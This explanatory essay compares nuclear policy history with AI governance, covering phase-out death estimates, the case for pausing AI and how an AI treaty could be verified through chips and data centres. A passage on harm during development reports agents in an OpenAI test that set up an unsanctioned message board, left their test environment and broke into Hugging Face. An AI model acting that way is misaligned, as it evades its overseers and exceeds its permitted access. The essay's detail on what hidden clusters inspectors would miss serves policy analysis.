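The lowest of these comes from Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), who also calculate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* that without the phase-out, fossil fuels would have supplied about 27% of German electricity in 2023 instead of 47%. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, first gave the middle figure and then raised it in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*. All of these estimates rely on models because individual deaths can't be attributed to reactor closures, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

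Loiacono and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about emissions. They compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of European countries that did not phase out their nuclear plants, with weights chosen to match the real Germany before the policy changed. For about six years, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the synthetic Germany's. The gap then narrowed, and by 2023 it had closed because Germany had expanded renewable power faster.

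Despite that result, the phase-out still caused harm. The earlier emissions remain in the atmosphere, and the smoke killed people. A Germany that had kept its reactors and built the same wind and solar farms would have burned less coal than either version. German electricity imports may also have raised emissions in neighbouring countries. If some of those countries are part of the comparison, the gap would look smaller than it was.

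#### Japan and Chernobyl

Japan lost nuclear power quickly after 2011, as reactors closed for inspection and stayed closed. Utilities bought fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, more in some regions than in others. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2021) compared these regions and found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. An early version of the study estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not explain the whole drop in use. The study is still useful because it identifies a harm unrelated to coal smoke.

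Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) found that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, countries built fewer reactors than their earlier growth would have predicted, and that the decline was concentrated in democracies. They traced part of the decline to political donations by American fossil-fuel companies and to British mining unions. They estimate that the resulting pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

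The estimate of how many years of life were lost because Chernobyl prevented new nuclear plants seems very high. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that reactors running from 1971 to 2009 prevented 1.84 million deaths. If each death would have shortened a life by ten years, those reactors saved about 18 million years of life, and the plants that Chernobyl prevented would have saved 17 times as much. This is only a rough check, because the two studies cover different periods and measure pollution differently. A more basic problem is that American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. The accident may have prevented a recovery in orders, but nobody can be sure that one was coming.

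### What the opponents got right

Opponents of nuclear power were often right about particular defects. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the cables that controlled the safety systems. The next year three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and told Congress that its reactors were unsafe. One of them had studied weaknesses in a containment design that Fukushima's reactors also used, although the 2011 accident there began with a different failure. In 1981, as protesters blockaded the Diablo Canyon plant in California, an engineer there discovered that builders had used the wrong diagrams for some of its earthquake supports.

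Fukushima's owner had a more direct warning in 2008, when its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but it did not build higher defences in time. The radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 150,000 left their homes, and Japanese authorities link over 2,000 deaths to the stress and disruption of the evacuation. Supporters of nuclear power can argue that moving so many frail people was an overreaction.

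Campaigners were also right that governments had no plan for the waste. The US government promised to start taking spent fuel from utilities in 1998 and still has nowhere to put it permanently. About 90,000 tonnes remain, most of it at the plants that produced it. The spent fuel has harmed very few people, so it is better evidence of a broken promise than of a danger to public health. Campaigners had a stronger case that civilian nuclear technology could help countries build weapons, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

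Opposition to nuclear power may have helped keep the number of deaths from reactors low. Lawsuits and public fear gave regulators a reason to require stronger safety systems, and companies a reason to avoid accidents. The mortality studies compare coal with reactors that operated under those requirements, so they do not show how many people would have died if the industry had built 1,000 plants under looser ones.

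### Does the argument apply to AI?

AI safety advocates can accept most of the evidence about coal and still reject Andreessen's conclusion, because the worst case for AI is worse than the worst case for nuclear power. Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident is likely to get, and the plant's other reactors kept producing electricity until 2000. People could study the accident and improve similar reactors. If humans permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, nobody would be able to learn from it.

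They can also point out that companies that built reactors generally assured the public that the reactors were safe, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Industries rarely raise such an alarm about their own products, but this evidence is not conclusive. Andreessen suspects that some executives want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors, and some nuclear insiders, such as the General Electric engineers, were worried too.

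Most proposals to pause AI also differ from reactor shutdowns because they would stop companies from training more powerful models but let people keep using the ones they have. This is closer to refusing to build new reactors. The best evidence that losing nuclear power caused deaths comes from Germany and Japan, where existing reactors stopped running. Estimates of the harm from not building new reactors are much less certain.

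Critics have good answers to some of this. Antinuclear campaigners also described catastrophes worse than anything that followed. Even a small, invented probability of extinction gives a huge expected death toll when multiplied by eight billion people, so warnings of extinction need evidence that it could happen. The recent incidents with AI agents offer some evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but not that this could cause extinction.

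The benefits of AI are also real, even if nobody can name the people who would miss out on them. A patient who dies in 2035 of a disease that AI could have helped cure in 2032 will probably never know. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, has said it would be tragic if humanity never developed AI.

Finally, a rule meant to be temporary can last indefinitely. California banned new nuclear plants until the government solved the waste problem, and the ban was still in force at the start of 2026. AI campaigners could reduce this risk by proposing a pause that expires on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. But some want a ban that ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, which might never happen.

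### When would a delay be worth its cost?

Andreessen's claim that any delay costs lives considers only one side of a comparison. A delay is worth its cost if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > yearly benefit forgone × years lost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 2 million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A five-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If developers used the time to make AI safer and cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the delay would save 80 million lives on average. Cutting the risk by only an eighth of a percentage point would save 10 million, as many as the delay would lose.

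The balance of risks and benefits is very different for nuclear power, which is estimated to prevent 76,000 deaths a year. If an accident could eventually kill 50,000 people, going without nuclear power for one year would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it were certain to prevent that accident. Someone can therefore support both nuclear power and a pause on AI without contradiction.

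However, small changes to the invented AI figures can reverse the answer:

| | Change in risk | Average lives saved by lower risk | Lives forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay | 1 point lower | 80 million | 10 million |
| Nobody repeals the rule for 50 years | 1 point lower | 80 million | 100 million |
| AI would save 30 million lives a year; five-year delay | 1 point lower | 80 million | 150 million |
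| A less careful developer takes the lead; five-year delay | 0.5 points higher | −40 million | 10 million |

Only the first delay does more good than harm. The last row is the most damaging case, because a delay that raises the risk does harm on both sides of the comparison. A delay that only moved the same danger five years into the future would also do more harm than good, because the first number in the comparison would be zero.

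Counting future generations makes the loss in a catastrophe much larger than 8 billion lives, which favours delay. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom considered only people alive now. Since they will all die eventually without radical medical progress, he compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He found that people alive now might reasonably accept quite a high risk of catastrophe. But under many of his assumptions, the best plan still included a short pause between building a very capable system and fully releasing it.

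The hardest number to estimate is how much slowing AI development would reduce risk, because nobody has run a superintelligent system, whereas nuclear engineers can learn from thousands of years of combined reactor operation. Andreessen's claim that *any* slowdown would cause more deaths than it prevented requires this reduction to be close to zero in every case, and he gives no argument for that. Advocates of a pause need to explain what developers would do with the extra time and why rivals would not use it to catch up.

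### The nuclear revival of 2025–26

Nuclear power has recently regained support in several countries that turned against it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law the same month. In early 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by the company responsible for Fukushima.

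AI companies are paying for part of the revival, because their data centres need large amounts of electricity day and night. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. The agreement persuaded the reactor's owner to plan a restart. In June 2025 Meta signed a similar agreement for an existing plant in Illinois, and that October Google backed the reopening of one in Iowa.

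Germany has not reversed its nuclear phase-out. According to Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026), the policy was still disputed in April 2026, and the head of the International Energy Agency had called it a "historic mistake". The owners are already dismantling the reactors, so a new law could not bring most of them back.

A legislature can repeal a restriction in one vote, but an industry takes much longer to recover. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget, partly because American companies had little recent experience of building them. Most of the nuclear electricity that technology companies have bought so far comes from plants that already existed.

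An AI pause would probably be easier to undo than restrictions on nuclear power. A company can store a trained model on a disk, and its researchers could keep their skills by working on safety or on smaller systems. Andreessen therefore has less reason to fear that a few years' delay would cripple the technology for decades. But this also makes a pause less reliable as protection. Restrictions on nuclear power often lasted while demand for electricity was growing slowly, and several gave way once large customers wanted more electricity. AI already has large customers who want more of it, so a government that paused it would immediately face pressure to lift the pause.

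## Where nuclear weapons and frontier AI differ

Nuclear technology and frontier AI differ in many ways besides how easily a government could undo a pause. Each difference makes some of the nuclear campaigners' methods less promising for AI and others more promising.

### How scholars use the comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, looked for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then followed up references. She kept 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas:

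- the early development of a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The scholars regularly acknowledged large differences between the two technologies. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to know when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

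This is a good defence of the comparison for researchers. But campaigners often want to copy a pledge, slogan or treaty that worked before, and the differences matter a great deal when they do. Hatz's method also favoured works that found the comparison useful. She left out works that discussed it without studying a nuclear case or recommending a policy, so her review can't show how often the comparison misleads people.

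### Companies instead of governments

Governments built every nuclear arsenal, but private companies build most frontier AI. Rebecca Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear policy, compared the two chains of command in War on the Rocks in September 2026. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors.

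This weakens the strategy that worked for opponents of missile defence, who had to persuade only a few officials with direct control over the weapons. An expert who persuades an American official about AI still needs that official to get a law through Congress or win over the companies. AI experts may also be less independent. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) observes that they are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were.

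Private ownership of frontier AI helps campaigners who work through courts, legislatures and the workforce. State legislators had little power over nuclear policy, but California has already regulated AI developers. Employees can also speak more freely than Joseph Rotblat could, because most of what they know is at most a trade secret, not classified information. We can be confident about this difference today, but it would shrink if the US government took over the leading projects.

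### A product that people use every day

American officials use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Gibbons points out that AI companies do nearly the opposite to make money, spreading their products as widely and quickly as they can. She concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI.

Everyday use of AI weakens the stigma against it, and a complete halt is harder to win support for because people would lose AI's benefits. But people can use a product and still distrust it, as American voters told pollsters in November, so this obstacle may be smaller than it seems.

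AI's benefits also give diplomats something to offer, as civilian nuclear technology did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz describes a "Chips for Peace" proposal, under which states that regulated frontier AI would share its benefits and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. A state could misuse such help, as India did with its Canadian reactor. This risk could be worse for AI, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model.

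### No Hiroshima and no agreement about the danger

By the end of 1945, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb does to a city. AI has caused alarming incidents but no comparable disaster, and experts still disagree about whether it could cause one. McNamara notes that some people see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival and think nuclear parallels distract from more realistic problems, such as failures in infrastructure that relies on AI.

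The lack of a shared example most harms mass protest and stigma, because stigma needs an act that people can recognize and condemn. It also complicates diplomacy. In 1963 both superpowers knew what a nuclear attack was, so they knew when to use the hotline. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident for the channel they plan to create. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events.

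This difference is easy to exaggerate. People agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they argued for decades about whether more weapons made one less likely. The Baruch Plan also failed, even though people remembered Hiroshima.

AI advocates can also quote developers who admit the danger. ControlAI cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Such statements make it easier for officials and employees to raise the subject without sounding like cranks.

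While people disagree about the danger of AI, funding independent tests of AI systems may persuade more officials than holding another march. This judgment is tentative, and a serious accident could quickly change it.

### Harm from building as well as from use

Unlike a warhead in storage, an AI system can do harm while its developers are still testing it. In July, OpenAI gave its agents a task that its designers thought impossible. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that they had to leave the test environment to succeed. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

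Deterrence is a poor fallback for AI because a threat of retaliation can restrain a government but not software that has escaped its owner's control. Hatz describes an attempt by some strategists to adapt the idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's project to gain dominance through superintelligence. The threat is meant to deter states from building such a system rather than from using it, but it works only if a rival notices the project in time.

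If developing frontier AI is itself dangerous, the case for refusing to work on it and for prohibiting it is stronger. An engineer who declines to train a model refuses to take part in the dangerous act itself, while a physicist who left a weapons laboratory was still several decisions away from a nuclear war. The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous development is, which the events of July did not settle.

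### A moving target that people can copy

Multiple warheads soon made SALT I's freeze on missile launchers much less useful, even though launchers took years to design and build. AI changes faster. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a treaty that capped the size of training runs would, after two years, allow models that would have needed nine times the cap when it took effect.

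Because AI develops faster than nuclear weapons did, fixed numerical limits are less useful for it, and a permanent agency that can revise them is more useful. This strengthens the case for paying experts during quiet years, since the agency would need staff. Fast development also makes slow diplomacy less effective. As McNamara notes, governments took about 25 years after the first atomic bombs to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force.

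AI models are harder to contain than warheads because they can be copied. Someone who steals a warhead has one weapon, whereas someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more. According to Hatz, scholars who want to control AI through its chips admit that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Once those weights are public, inspectors cannot collect them again. This weakens any non-proliferation strategy that begins after a dangerous model exists, and strengthens the case for campaigning to prevent its training.

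### How inspectors checked missiles and uranium

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments verified test bans, limits on missiles and bombers, and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Missiles were fairly easy to check. To verify the first treaties, each superpower relied on satellites and other intelligence. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each government also gave the other a list of its missiles, with their locations and dimensions. Inspectors visited 10 to 28 times a year, depending on the treaty, and mostly counted and measured. Serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. At three missile assembly plants, 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked every outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile.

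Uranium and plutonium are harder to control because power stations use them legally. Governments declare how much they hold and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts. They weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras. Depending on the material, they return monthly, quarterly or yearly, so that they would notice a loss before a government could finish a bomb.

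Inspectors can detect missing material without measuring every container precisely. Suppose a plant has 1,000 containers and its managers have secretly taken a little material from 100 of them. Inspectors who precisely measure 22 randomly chosen containers have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the managers instead took a lot from only ten containers, inspectors would have to check about 205 for the same chance, but a quick, rough measurement would reveal each large loss. The IAEA combines both methods and aims for a detection rate of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

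In about 50 years, no government is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a facility under these full safeguards. Inspectors did much worse at finding facilities that governments hid. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while under inspection, and Iraq came close to a bomb. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared material or activities.

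Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each nuclear verification system, though few governments had tried to cheat them, and successful cheating would not appear in the record. His conclusion about AI was hopeful but covered only rules on training that uses thousands of specialized chips, with checks built into the chips. He thought that if researchers first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's data, and governments set up a limited inspection system early, the remaining problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Starting with a limited system has precedent, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The system might also be affordable, given that the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022.

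### Tracking chips, data centres and training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Inspectors would have to track new chips, monitor how known chips are used, and find hidden chips.

New chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nuclear inspectors never had so few suppliers to watch, because many countries have uranium. This small number of suppliers is probably the biggest practical advantage that AI safety advocates have over nuclear campaigners. It should last for some years, because nobody could build a competitive chip factory in secret today.

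#### Monitoring known chips

A missile can be recognised by sight, but two racks of identical chips may be running different jobs, one permitted and one prohibited. Baker and four colleagues returned to this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes overlapping layers of checks, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some involving its staff. Inspectors could tap network cables, measure power use, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match.

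The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs need fast connections between many chips, so these limits would help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use of an existing model. If the checks were still inadequate, owners would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Several of these methods need more research, but switching off the power is a dependable last resort.

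#### Finding hidden chips

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual on such a small building. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

What an undetected site could do depends on the treaty's limit. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and the times below assume training uses 40% of that capacity.

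| Hidden chips | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Time to reach 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | About 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | About a month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unless somebody disguises them | About 3 days | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is hard to disguise | About 7 hours | About 10 months |

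The table's lower figure is the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and two of the other proposals use the higher one. The lower limit would prevent more of the dangerous models, but somebody could break it in a month with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. The higher limit would be much easier to enforce, at least until better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. Monthly inspections, like those at some nuclear plants, would come far too late to stop a three-day violation, so known sites would need continuous monitoring.

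Paper records help trace AI chips, but they leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out that a determined government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However, their detection threshold rests on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

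Anyone violating an agreement could also split training across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends focusing on chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because new training methods will let many data centres work as one.

#### Limits on research

Limits on research would be the hardest to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers usually need far more chips to confirm that an idea works in a large model, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect the research.

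Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. For now, a secret project would need some of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI, and any of them might report it. If AI systems take over the research, a government could run such a project with very few people who might report it.

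Scher, Koopmanschap and Barten all work for organizations that worry about human extinction from AI, and Scher's employer wants an international halt. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties, so their account of what inspectors would miss deserves more trust than a sceptic's.

An agreement on AI could therefore be strong at declared sites and weak against secret ones, much as nuclear inspections were before the discoveries in Iraq. Because secret sites are hard to find, AI employees have a more important role than most nuclear scientists had. A researcher who knows about a secret project may do more good by reporting it than by quietly resigning. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects.

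### More rivals of more kinds

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled nearly all nuclear weapons. The United States and China lead in AI, but several companies compete within each country, and developers elsewhere can build on models that others release. A US-China AI freeze would therefore leave out more actors than Forsberg's US-Soviet nuclear freeze would have. Talks between the two governments' experts are also less likely to be enough.

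The gap between the leading countries in AI may be small enough to make their race more dangerous. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and in which spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

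Smaller countries may have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models. They also asked the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, loosely modeled on the IAEA, according to The Tribune. The United States and China did not sign. The nuclear powers similarly boycotted the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, and the countries that backed it had nothing those powers needed. But the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machinery, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Both could threaten to withhold supplies, though they depend on American protection and might not want to threaten Washington.

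National laws also look more promising than they did for nuclear weapons. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so Congress could restrain much of frontier AI development without a treaty. The effect would depend on how quickly Chinese developers caught up, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

### Does nuclear language encourage a race?

Advocates usually compare AI to the bomb to urge caution, but some officials have drawn the opposite lesson. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". McNamara adds that President Putin has compared Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear weapons effort, and argues that leaders who treat AI as an arms race intensify the competition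 and risk encouraging unsafe practices.

The quotations show that officials use nuclear language to justify racing, but not that the language made anyone race, since people who already wanted to beat China would naturally cite a famous American success. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing the comparison makes officials more competitive. It is still reasonable to worry that it could, because the Manhattan Project gave the United States four years as the only country with the bomb, and a senator who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons may conclude that his country should build it first.

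Most of the scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. The comparison can also support caution. Gibbons uses it to argue for delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI systems that improve themselves. Campaigners who want to avoid encouraging a race could choose narrower examples, such as the 1963 hotline, which shows that two rivals can face the same danger and doesn't suggest that AI is a weapon one of them could win with.
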